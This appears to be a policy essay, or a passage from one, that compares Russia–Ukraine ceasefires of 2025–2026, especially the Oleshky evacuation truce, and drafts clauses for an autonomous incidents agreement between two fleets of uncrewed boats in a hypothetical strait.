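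Ukraine had wanted a full 30-day ceasefire. Putin declined, questioning how anyone would monitor it and whether Ukraine would use the time to mobilize soldiers and obtain Western weapons. He then declared two shorter truces himself, a 30-hour truce at Easter and a three-day truce in May around Victory Day, when Russia celebrates the defeat of Nazi Germany.

Even the 30-hour Easter truce gave troops time to get ready. A Ukrainian brigade near Lyman said the Russians opposite were preparing routes for heavy equipment (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Russians use Easter truce to prepare routes for heavy equipment*). Firstpost's *Russia used 'Easter truce' to improve frontline positions, says Ukraine* (2025) relays Ukrainian claims of such preparations on at least two parts of the front. The May truce did not stop the fighting. The Nightly's *Ukraine, Russia accuse each other of violating truce* describes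 clashes along the entire front line while Zelensky waited for an answer to his offer of a 30-day ceasefire.

### Three pauses in early 2026

The energy pause of late January 2026 was a verbal arrangement. Conflict Intelligence Team (2026), a group of investigators who follow the war, summarizes a New York Times article that gives two versions of how it began. In one, Trump asked Putin not to strike Ukrainian cities for a week, and Zelensky learned of Putin's agreement from the news. In the other, Ukrainian negotiators proposed the pause at talks in Abu Dhabi. OSW, a Polish research institute, records another massive Russian attack on the night of 3 February. Without a written start date, Ukraine would have struggled to prove that the attack came before the pause was due to end.

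During the Easter truce that April, a Ukrainian researcher reported that Russia was openly moving equipment through Mariupol to the northern Donetsk region (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia amasses troops in northern Donetsk region amid Easter ceasefire*, 2026). OSW notes that Russia's General Staff alleged 6,558 Ukrainian violations of what appears to be the same truce.

The United States brokered a third truce for 9–11 May, again covering the whole front. NV's *ISW says Russia used ceasefire to reinforce positions* reports that Ukraine counted 51 clashes on the first day, while Russia alleged 8,970 Ukrainian violations. Nobody can compare these figures without knowing what each side counted.

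Satellites offered better evidence because neither army controls them. According to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), cited in Euromaidan Press' *Moscow’s Victory Day ceasefire reduced combat but became Russia’s stockpile window* (2026), NASA's fire-detection data showed less fighting during the truce, but not an end to it. The satellites can't show who fired, and they may miss a small drone.

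One Ukrainian brigade reported that strikes by one type of Russian drone, the Molniya, increased during the truce. Its spokesperson guessed that the Russians had saved the drones up beforehand. If so, announcing the truce in advance postponed some attacks instead of preventing them. ISW also thought that Russia had used the lull to redeploy troops covertly, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia exploits ceasefire with Ukraine for strengthening frontline positions* (2026).

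The two sides also wanted different things from the truce. PBS's *Russia accuses Ukraine of violating U.S.-brokered three-day ceasefire* reports that the truce protected the 9 May parade in Moscow, and that Zelensky mocked Russia's fear of drones by declaring Red Square temporarily off-limits to Ukrainian strikes.

### The "energy ceasefire" of October 2026

On 11 October 2026, Trump announced that an energy ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine had taken effect, but neither government had confirmed it. Zelensky learned of it from the media and was still waiting for the terms the next day. The Kremlin said only that contacts were continuing, and its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, declined to say whether the ceasefire would apply only to oil refineries, according to the Moscow Times article *Zelensky Accuses Russia of Breaking Energy Ceasefire as Kremlin Says Talks Ongoing* (2026).

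A ceasefire covering only refineries would have helped Russia more, because Russia was losing fuel production to Ukrainian drones, while Ukraine has a single, badly damaged refinery. Zelensky therefore said that Ukraine would spare refineries only if Russia spared the Ukrainian power grid, as Fornusek (2026) reports in *'We have one refinery'*. Trump also had an interest in stopping the refinery attacks, because he blamed them for high diesel prices before the US midterm elections on 3 November and had just agreed to let Russia sell diesel to the United States. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, US officials had threatened to withhold intelligence and weapons sales unless the attacks stopped.

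Overnight into 12 October, Ukraine's drones appeared not to attack the refineries, but Russia hit gas production sites in the Kharkiv region. Ukraine also reported a strike on a power plant, according to CBS News' *Ukraine's Zelenskyy says it's "increasingly evident that Russia is unwilling"* (2026). In all, Russia struck six Ukrainian energy sites that day.

The next night Russia hit no energy sites, KSL reports. It still attacked cities and transport, and one missile came down about a kilometer from a heating plant in Lviv. Nobody outside Russia could tell whether it had spared the energy sites on purpose, because choosing other targets for one night looks the same as observing a ceasefire.

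On 14 October Russia launched 39 ballistic missiles and more than 120 drones, damaging 26 energy facilities and leaving 600,000 people without power, according to the Indian outlet Aaj Tak (2026). Zelensky then declared the truce over, and hours later Ukraine attacked a refinery in the Ryazan region, as Blann (2026) reports in *Ukraine resumes attacks on Russian oil refineries, officials say, after brief truce*. Peskov said Russia had not noticed Ukraine halting its attacks at all, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Ukraine Hits Russian Oil Refinery as Zelensky Says He’s ‘Done’*.

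Zelensky later said Ukraine had decided to spare the refineries for at least 72 hours while striking other targets. "No one thanked us for those three days," he said, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine paused attacks on oil refineries for 3 days*. Russia had publicly promised nothing in return, so it lost nothing by ignoring the pause.

A longer lull followed the Ryazan attack. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in London Loves Business' *‘The fires are burning again’ as Ukraine resumes deadly attacks*, reported that Ukraine's long-range strike units had informally stopped attacking refineries under American pressure and expected to hold off until after the midterms. The lull ended early. Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, said on 30 October that Ukraine had attacked three refineries and a gas-chemical complex overnight. He acknowledged "a lull that lasted a certain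 time", according to Naharnet's *Ukraine has resumed strikes on Russian oil refineries, Russia says* (2026).

Negotiators have not revived the idea. At talks in Abu Dhabi in November, the Russian side claimed to have no mandate to discuss stopping attacks on the power grid, according to Dixon and Beznosiuk's opinion article *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* (2026). Later that month, Ukraine proposed a truce in the Black Sea to protect food exports. Deutschlandfunk's *Ukraine will Waffenruhe im Schwarzen Meer zur Sicherung des Lebensmittelexports* (2026) reports that Russia wanted the truce to cover oil shipments and to end Ukraine's attacks on the Russian oil sector, which Ukraine would accept only as part of a broader energy ceasefire. In the week to 5 December, Ukraine recorded 79 attacks on its energy and fuel sites, according to Fraza's *Weekly Digest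 of Events in Ukraine (November 29* (2026), and the two sides had no date for further talks.

### The Oleshky ceasefire

Oleshky is a Russian-occupied town on the Dnipro River, across from the Ukrainian-held city of Kherson. About 24,000 people lived there before the war. Fewer than 2,000 remained by October 2026, without running water or heating and with very little food, according to the Irish Times article *Could a Melania Trump-brokered truce for Oleshky help end the Russia-Ukraine war?* (2026). Mines and drones had made the roads too dangerous for people to bring in supplies or escape.

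The White House credits Melania Trump with brokering the ceasefire, which the parties announced on 23 October. But Le Monde, as relayed in UA.News' *The evacuation of Oleshky residents was organized by the intelligence services* (2026), reports that the two countries' military intelligence services had already negotiated directly for four months. Both accounts can be true if the services settled the practical details and the Americans helped the two governments accept them.

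Russia and Ukraine disagree about whose town Oleshky is, so Melania Trump's representative suggested two documents, according to a New York Times article summarized by the Ukrainian outlet Slovo i Dilo (2026). The Russian text described Oleshky as part of Russia and the Ukrainian text described it as occupied territory, but both contained the same hour-by-hour plan. Fleets A and B could use two texts in the same way to agree on a line in the strait without deciding who owns the water.

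The 140-hour ceasefire ran from 3 a.m. on 27 October to 11 p.m. on 1 November. For the first three days Russian troops cleared mines from the roads. The human rights commissioners of both countries, Dmytro Lubinets and Yana Lantratova, then entered the town with aid. Residents could stay, leave for Ukraine or leave for Russia. Those who chose Ukraine traveled through Russia and Belarus, as Altman (2026) recounts in *Ukraine Regretting White House-Brokered Temporary Ceasefire In Strategic Riverside Town Of Oleshky*.

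Shortly before the truce began, outsiders still did not know how anyone would monitor it. Slovo i Dilo reports that Russia's and Ukraine's security services opened a direct line and used it to coordinate the troops. Each side could fly two drones to watch for violations. An American broadcaster and a Ukrainian film crew also followed the operation. David Arakhamia, one of the Ukrainian negotiators, thought this had shown how to verify a local ceasefire without relying only on rival intelligence claims.

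Getting the troops to stop was harder than either government's announcement suggested. Meduza's *If this works, it will be the first real ceasefire* (2026) relays Ukrainska Pravda's interviews with people involved. Ukrainian units asked several times for guarantees that nothing bad would happen if they stopped. One source thought Russia's rigid chain of command made compliance easier there than in Ukraine's decentralized army. The organizers intended the ceasefire partly to give commanders on both sides practice in carrying out a political order to stop.

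An order to stop would be much easier to carry out in the strait if it went to software, which would not need guarantees. But a crew that hesitates might notice that the order is forged or that the enemy is about to attack.

Both commissioners reported no violations in the first 30 hours, although the two countries kept attacking each other elsewhere, according to ABC News' *Ceasefire in Russian-occupied Ukrainian city holds for first 30 hours, officials say* (2026). They also reported none when the ceasefire ended. Nearly 800 people left Oleshky, according to Melania Trump. On the Ukrainian bank, the police, the Red Cross and volunteers used the ceasefire to move another 180 people, some of them cut off for almost two years, to safer places, Lidovky.cz reports.

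### How Russia used the 140 hours

On 2 November Ukraine's General Staff accused Russia of rotating units, strengthening its positions, extending the anti-drone protection on its roads and bringing in ammunition, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia exploits ceasefire to mask military movements, General Staff says*. Ukraine's military said that the agreement had banned large movements of troops and equipment. Kyiv Independent's *What Russia's military buildup during Oleshky ceasefire could mean for Kherson Oblast* (2026) reports the 34th Marine Brigade's claims that Russia had brought in 1,000 more soldiers, advanced 20 kilometers closer to the line of contact and flown reconnaissance drones over the Ukrainian bank.

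Peskov did not deny the accusation. He said he did not know the details of what Russian forces had done and referred questions to Russia's Defense Ministry. He also said one could safely assume Ukraine had used the time to regroup too, which he called common practice, according to HotNews.ro's *Răspunsul lui Peskov după ce Rusia a fost acuzată*. RMF24's *Rosja wykorzystała rozejm do przerzucenia wojsk* points out that Moscow had repeatedly opposed a wider ceasefire, arguing that Ukraine would regroup.

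Sky News provides the closest thing to independent evidence. Its journalists visited the brigade's command center and reviewed drone footage of armored vehicles in the streets and soldiers carrying supplies into houses with basements. The footage also showed soldiers taking food that the aid convoy had left at the hospital for civilians, according to the Ukrainian outlet Focus (2026). But Ukrainian drones had filmed all of this, and the brigade had no reason to show what its own side was doing. Altman could not verify the Ukrainian claims.

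The footage makes it likely that Russia resupplied its troops. The figures for soldiers and distance are much less certain, because the brigade's claims are the only evidence for them. Peskov's claim about Ukraine is plausible, since any army would be tempted to rest and resupply, but he offered no evidence for it.

Even if both sides regrouped during the ceasefire, Russia would have gained more from it. Ukrainian drones had earlier driven most Russian troops out of Oleshky and the land behind it, and only continued fire kept them out. When the fire stopped, Russian vehicles could return. A lieutenant colonel in the brigade said that Russian troops had had almost no freedom to move on the roads but now drove along them day and night, according to Babel's *They brought in equipment and supplies, conducted a rotation*. Clearing the mines for the aid convoys probably helped military trucks too.

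The same problem would arise in the strait if A kept B out of an area only by threatening to fire at any boat that entered. B could then enter the area during a pause without firing a shot. A would need a rule that nobody may enter the area while the pause lasts.

Oleksandr Prokudin, who governs the Ukrainian-held part of the region, said of the positions in Oleshky: "It took us about a year to eliminate what they have now restored." He expected more drone attacks on Kherson. In the first week after the ceasefire, Russian attacks killed one person and injured 26 in the region. These casualty figures can't isolate the buildup's effect, because Russia was already attacking the area heavily before the pause. An analyst and soldiers who spoke to the Kyiv Independent doubted that a large offensive would follow soon.

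On 2 November, Lubinets still said that neither side had reported a violation, including the movement of heavy equipment, which is harder to explain. He and the army may have applied different standards. He also had a reason not to accuse Russia, because he was exploring further humanitarian missions with Lantratova. During the evacuation, Ukraine had a strong reason to keep the pause going to protect the civilians, whatever its drones were filming. Designers of pause mechanisms should expect the same incentive whenever a pause protects people in the enemy's hands.

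### Repairs at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

There have been other local ceasefires, all shorter than the one in Oleshky. Russia has occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since March 2022, and the fighting keeps cutting the power lines that supply its cooling pumps. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has negotiated local ceasefires so that technicians can repair the lines. The fourth came in January 2026, according to Online.ua's *Ukraine and Russia agree to local ceasefire*.

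Once the seventh ceasefire took effect in September, troops or specialists had to clear mines from around the damaged line before Ukrainian technicians could repair it while an IAEA team watched. Yeni Safak's *IAEA ceasefire enables Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* reports that the plant was running out of diesel for its emergency generators and faced a complete loss of power within days. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that both sides had engaged constructively, according to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

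But the repairs don't prevent further attacks. World Nuclear News reports in *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) that the plant lost its last external power line on 25 November, its 28th complete loss of outside power in the war, and that Grossi began seeking a ninth ceasefire. The ceasefire took effect on 5 December, according to Hyatt's *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs* (2026).

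The two sides took ten days to arrange their ninth ceasefire, even though they could copy the eight earlier ones and had a nuclear accident to avoid. In September, they had needed 16 days. An exchange between machines would leave no time to arrange a ceasefire, so enemies who want a mutual pause at machine speed would have to agree on its terms in peacetime.

### The pauses compared

| Pause | Terms | Length | Monitor | Alleged violations | End |
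|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy moratorium, March–April 2025 | No long-range strikes on energy sites | 30 days | None known; complaints went to Washington | Drone and artillery attacks on power and gas sites | Lapsed amid accusations |
| Easter 2025 | Halt along the front | 30 hours | None known | Russian preparations for heavy equipment | Expired |
| Victory Day 2025 | Halt along the front | 3 days | None known | Continued fighting | Expired |
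| Energy pause, January 2026 | Verbal; no strikes on cities or energy | A week | None known | Sides could not point to a text | Massive Russian attack on 3 February |
| Easter 2026 | Halt along the front | Easter weekend | None known | Russian redeployment; probably the 6,558 violations Russia alleged | Expired |
| Victory Day 2026 | Halt along the front | 3 days | None known; satellites detected fires | Continued attacks by both sides; Russian redeployment | Expired |
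| "Energy ceasefire", October 2026 | Never confirmed | None set | None known | Russian strikes on energy sites from 12 October | Ukraine resumed on 15 October, then again after a lull |
| Oleshky, October–November 2026 | Local halt; according to Ukraine, no large troop movements | 140 hours | Two drones per side, a direct line, journalists | None during the pause; a Russian buildup alleged afterwards | Expired on schedule |
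| Nuclear plant repairs, ninth from 5 December 2026 | Local halt around a power line | Time needed for repairs | IAEA team | Fighting has repeatedly cut power between ceasefires | Varies |

### Why Oleshky held

The pause around Oleshky was narrow in scope, had a fixed end, served a purpose both sides accepted and involved direct contact between them. These features could explain why nobody reported an attack there, though the other pauses make some of these explanations more convincing than others.

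*Narrow scope* has the best support. The pauses for Oleshky and the plant repairs each covered a small area, so few commanders had to receive the order, and observers could watch most of the places that mattered. The holiday truces covered the entire front and never stopped the fighting completely. The size of the area matters more here than the number of target types. The energy pauses covered one kind of target spread over two countries, which left many strikes open to dispute.

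A *fixed end* was clearly not enough, because the holiday truces had one too. It may still reassure a government that the pause won't become permanent. The humanitarian mission at Oleshky ended on 30 October, according to Anews, but the ceasefire ran for about two more days. The extra time helped people on the Ukrainian bank but also gave Russia longer to bring in supplies. Ending the ceasefire when the mission was complete, with a deadline in case the mission took too long, would have left less time to exploit.

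Ukraine wanted the evacuation so that it could get its citizens back. Experts told the Kyiv Independent for *Why did Russia agree to the Oleshky ceasefire?* (2026) that Russia could present itself as their rescuer and perhaps improve its standing with the White House before peace talks. A *shared purpose* therefore needs only an outcome that both sides prefer to continued fighting. Both would suffer from an accident at the nuclear plant, for example. By contrast, sparing Russia's refineries in the October energy ceasefire mainly benefited Russia and American drivers, and Ukraine got nothing it could count on in return.

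Direct contact probably helped at Oleshky, because officers could ask about a shot before returning fire. But the plant ceasefires relied on the IAEA as a go-between, so a trusted third party may work as well. The security services had also spent months preparing, so a direct line between officers who have never agreed on a plan might achieve much less.

These features were all present at Oleshky, so the case can't show which of them mattered. The ceasefire there also had features that a designer can't easily copy. The US president's wife had attached her name to it, the pope had appealed to both presidents, and both governments wanted Trump's approval. Any of these could have made an attack unusually damaging for the side that launched it.

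The most troubling explanation is that Russia held its fire because it was gaining from the pause. If 140 quiet hours let it recover a town that Ukrainian drones had made almost unusable for its troops, it stood to lose something valuable by breaking the ceasefire. In terms of the compliance condition, cheating by movement would have raised Russia's payoff from not firing. A monitor who counted only shots would have recorded the ceasefire as a success despite the cheating.

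One success is also weak statistical evidence, because even if such ceasefires held only half the time, the first would have had an even chance of holding. The nine ceasefires at the nuclear plant add some support for small, practical pauses, but they are not independent tests because they all involved the same site, mediator and danger.

A second local truce elsewhere on the front, with less publicity and a stricter rule on troop movements, would be a much better test than the Oleshky ceasefire. Before that ceasefire began, the Kremlin said it might set a precedent, according to Reuters' *Explainer-Oleshky*. On 2 November Peskov said no similar truces were planned for the time being, although Lantratova announced monthly aid deliveries to Oleshky.

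## From the Incidents at Sea Agreement to an autonomous incidents agreement

In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set rules in peacetime for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Several writers on military AI now want similar rules for autonomous weapons.

### What the 1972 agreement does

When foreign warships approach in contested water, a captain may misjudge their type or purpose. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that the Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to use notification and shared information to stop such misunderstandings from escalating. It also restricts dangerous maneuvers. Shugart notes that the agreement draws heavily on existing rules of behavior and means of communication, so crews did not have to learn an entirely new system.

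On 14 March 2023 the US Air Force lost a drone in international airspace over the Black Sea after a Russian fighter jet struck it. The Russian pilot had dumped fuel and flown in front of the drone. In Shugart's reading, these maneuvers would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew, but did not because it was a drone. That distinction may have made sense when nearly every military aircraft had a pilot, but an armed drone programmed to defend itself could, like a pilot, treat such a maneuver as an attack.

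### How well such agreements have worked

In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre referred to the 1972 agreement's "perceived success" in reducing accidental escalation. Five years later, Horowitz called the reduction in risk mild. The more cautious judgment seems wiser, because governments usually sign such agreements when they already want fewer clashes, so clashes might have declined anyway.

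Judging an agreement requires the number of encounters as well as the number of incidents. Suppose two navies have 40 incidents in 400 encounters the year before an agreement, and 20 in 200 the year after. The number of incidents has halved, but each encounter is as dangerous as before.

In 1989, Washington and Moscow signed a further agreement on preventing dangerous military activities. The United States and China followed with an agreement on maritime consultations in 1998 and a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014, but CNAS observes that incidents between them continued. One reason may be that the two governments disagree about their rights at sea. According to Shugart, China may regard an encounter in the Taiwan Strait as taking place in its own waters, while the United States would see backing down as a betrayal of free navigation. Rules for preventing accidents also do little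 if, as he thinks, China wants American forces to feel at risk near its coast.

India and China had several agreements to reduce tension along their border, including limits on military buildups, but their troops still fought a series of deadly clashes from 2020. Shugart thinks the agreements may have reduced the number of deaths. An agreement can have some value even if it fails to prevent a fight, though nobody can observe how many people would have died without it.

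### The gaps for uncrewed craft

Shugart examined how the existing rules apply when nobody is aboard.

| Rules | Gap for uncrewed craft |
|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement, 1972 | Maneuvers that would be violations near a crewed aircraft may be allowed near a drone |
| US–China memorandum, 2014 | Its definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships |
| Supplement to the memorandum, 2015 | Unclear on how uncrewed aircraft should avoid collisions, with little on how they should treat each other |
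| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014, a multinational agreement | Excludes uncrewed vessels as warships and provides no way to communicate with them |
| International collision regulations | Need new rules on lights, sounds and distress signals, and on the duties of masters and remote operators |

Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. If uncrewed warships fall outside the memorandum, a navy could argue after a collision that it may tow away the other side's damaged boat and study it.

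He offers three ways to close the gaps. The United States could declare, alone or with allies, that it will apply the existing agreements to uncrewed craft. This would be quick but might make China more suspicious. The two governments could instead make small revisions that extend the agreements to uncrewed craft. Or they could negotiate new commitments, such as keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft and, during a crisis, naming areas where such craft would operate unarmed.

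The small revisions seem the best place to start, because neither side would have to reveal anything about its software. Even these may be hard to agree on. Shugart warns that negotiations can use up trust, and that China tends to want trust before it accepts verification, whereas Western governments use verification to build trust. China also tends to think inspections favor the stronger side.

### The proposed autonomous incidents agreement

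Horowitz and Scharre go beyond revising older agreements and propose an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous systems behave, especially in the air and at sea. It could also require states to share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and give their militaries a way to consult, possibly including a hotline for use during an incident. Horowitz and Scharre think the agreement could work without being legally binding, provided governments write it down so that each knows what to expect.

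They aim to prevent accidental escalation and to make it clearer how far people intended a machine's actions. This was already a practical concern in 2021, because drones had been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

Horowitz's 2026 version of the agreement puts more weight on sharing information and would build on existing US–Chinese talks about maritime incidents. He points out how hard it is to show that a software failure was an accident. Investigators can question a sailor who made a mistake, along with his shipmates. But if the software on an autonomous boat fails, the state operating it can only tell the other state that the program went wrong, and the other state has no way to check.

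Horowitz, however, expects the United States to be wary of disclosures that could help China make its AI more reliable, and so more effective in combat. He thinks the easiest measures to agree on would improve safety without improving capability, as coded locks do for nuclear weapons, but admits that it is unclear how this would work technically. A shared format for pause messages might qualify, since it would help neither side find or hit a target.

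Neither proposal sets out a pause after an incident. Both would let officers talk while the boats remained free to fire.

### Chinese views and the AI-incident channel

In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, published an article calling for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI. He used the 1972 agreement as his example, according to CNAS. The article suggests that the subject is not taboo in the Chinese military, though it does not commit his government.

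In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence".

The announcement did not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to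 agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked who would sit at each end of the line.

The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian raised similar concerns in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, arguing that China and the United States should define what counts as a major risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and agree on what happens if one side fails to report.

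It is unconfirmed whether the officials' exchange took place by the end of November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first round in September, and that the next was set for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as planned for that month.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a broader Chinese account, in which Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control.

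TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even if both kept to Bessent's version, it might not affect what happens in the strait, because one boat returning fire would hardly count as a major military operation, and a commander who sent the fleet on patrol could claim that a human was involved.

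The AI channel also seems a poor place to report a collision between boats. A finance minister and a vice premier lead the dialogue, officials are preparing it as part of trade talks, and the experts quoted above are mostly concerned with hacking. The maritime talks that Horowitz would build on are a better fit, because a collision report should go straight to naval officers who can order boats to turn away.

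### Clauses for the strait

An agreement between A and B could answer these questions for one place and one kind of accident. It might contain nine clauses.

| Clause | Rule | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All uncrewed military craft in the strait count as their owner's warships or military aircraft | Which craft are present |
| Conduct | Keep 500 meters from the other side's craft; no jamming, blinding of sensors or dumping of fuel | Tracks and radio signals |
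| Self-defense | A collision or a lost radio link is never enough reason to fire | Only what the boats do afterwards |
| Notice | Announce the dates, area and rough size of each patrol a week ahead | The number of boats that arrive |
| Pause | After a collision or a shot, all forces able to reach the strait stop attacks for 15 minutes, and the fleets move 17 kilometers apart | Launches and positions |
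| Contact | Named duty officers speak within five minutes | Whether the other officer answers |
| Wreckage | Only the owner may recover a damaged boat, using an unarmed vessel | Positions |
| Records | Exchange tracks, times and radio messages within three days, but no software | Its own records of the same event |
| Review | Naval officers and engineers meet within a month of an incident, and twice a year in any case | Attendance and answers |

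The pause would use the kind of stand-down message described earlier and leave point defense on. The review needs engineers because people with little knowledge or experience of AI tend to be overconfident about it, as Horowitz reports from his research with Lauren Kahn. An officer who is overconfident in his own boats may be too quick to blame the other side's for an incident.

### A collision

Suppose a boat from each fleet approaches the other head-on, each at 10 meters a second. When they are 500 meters apart, they are 25 seconds from colliding, which is too little time for an officer to investigate. Ten minutes' warning would require a distance of 12 kilometers, which two fleets of 100 boats could hardly keep in a strait. The boats' software therefore has to apply the conduct clause.

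The clause as written has two faults. First, it does not specify which way boats should turn. If two boats meet head-on and A's turns right while B's turns left, they remain on a collision course. The agreement should require both to turn right, since neither side gains by doing otherwise if the other complies. Second, B could use the distance rule to close the strait. Twenty boats parked a kilometer apart would block a strait 20 kilometers wide, because A's boats could not pass within 500 meters of any of them. The clause needs an exception for passage at low speed, or a ban on parking boats in a line.

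If the boats collide anyway, the self-defense clause applies first. A boat that registers a sudden blow and loses half its sensors might classify the collision as an attack, but the clause requires it to hold fire. Suppose A's boat has a fault and fires regardless, starting the doubling exchange. If the pause message goes out automatically and both fleets stop within three seconds of that shot, they will have fired three munitions, one from A and two from B.

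The fleets then turn away from each other, each moving at 20 meters a second. Boats that were side by side are out of range of each other's 5-kilometer munitions after about two minutes, and 17 kilometers apart after about seven. Most of the danger is therefore in the first two minutes. The officers finish their ten-minute review with five minutes left to agree on an extension.

B's damaged boat is still adrift with its munitions and software aboard. A may say it has to tow the boat away because the drifting boat endangers shipping, and this may be true. Letting B send an unarmed tug removes that excuse, although A could then complain that B was using the tug to spy.

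Three days later the two sides exchange records. Suppose A's engineers have found that glare from a low sun on the waves kept its boat from detecting B's. If A explains this, B learns how to make A's other boats fail. A could instead say only that it has found a fault, and withdraw every boat with that software until it has repaired them. B cannot check the claim, but it can see that the boats have gone, and A would be unlikely to give up patrols just to support a lie.

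B may also have rammed A's boat on purpose. The tracks would show B's boat turning left into A's path, but a faulty program would produce the same track. Regular meetings help because officers can look at several incidents together, though they would need patience. Suppose the fleets have four collisions in the year before the agreement and one in the year after, with the same number of encounters each year. If the agreement had made no difference, a result at least that favorable would occur by chance about 19 percent of the time.

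### In a crisis

Horowitz expects an autonomous incidents agreement to work best in peacetime. Shugart similarly warns, based on scenario exercises, that such measures may fail in a full-blown crisis.

The clauses would probably fail at different times. The notice clause would fail first, because neither fleet would want to announce where its boats will be next week. A government preparing to attack would also stop sharing records, and might order its duty officer not to answer. The pause might last a little longer, provided each side still thought the other wanted to avoid a war.

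Shugart also describes how governments in a crisis might use uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, risking or destroying them to show resolve without killing anyone. This could lead to more clashes between machines, and B might sink one of A's boats deliberately and not want to pass it off as an accident. A pause would still give both governments fifteen minutes to decide whether to stop at one boat, but only if B accepted the pause.

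A can follow some of the clauses without B's cooperation. Its boats can turn right, hold fire after a collision and move away, whether or not B has sent a message or still honors the agreement. A should put these rules into its own software before it starts negotiating, and test that they work when nobody answers.
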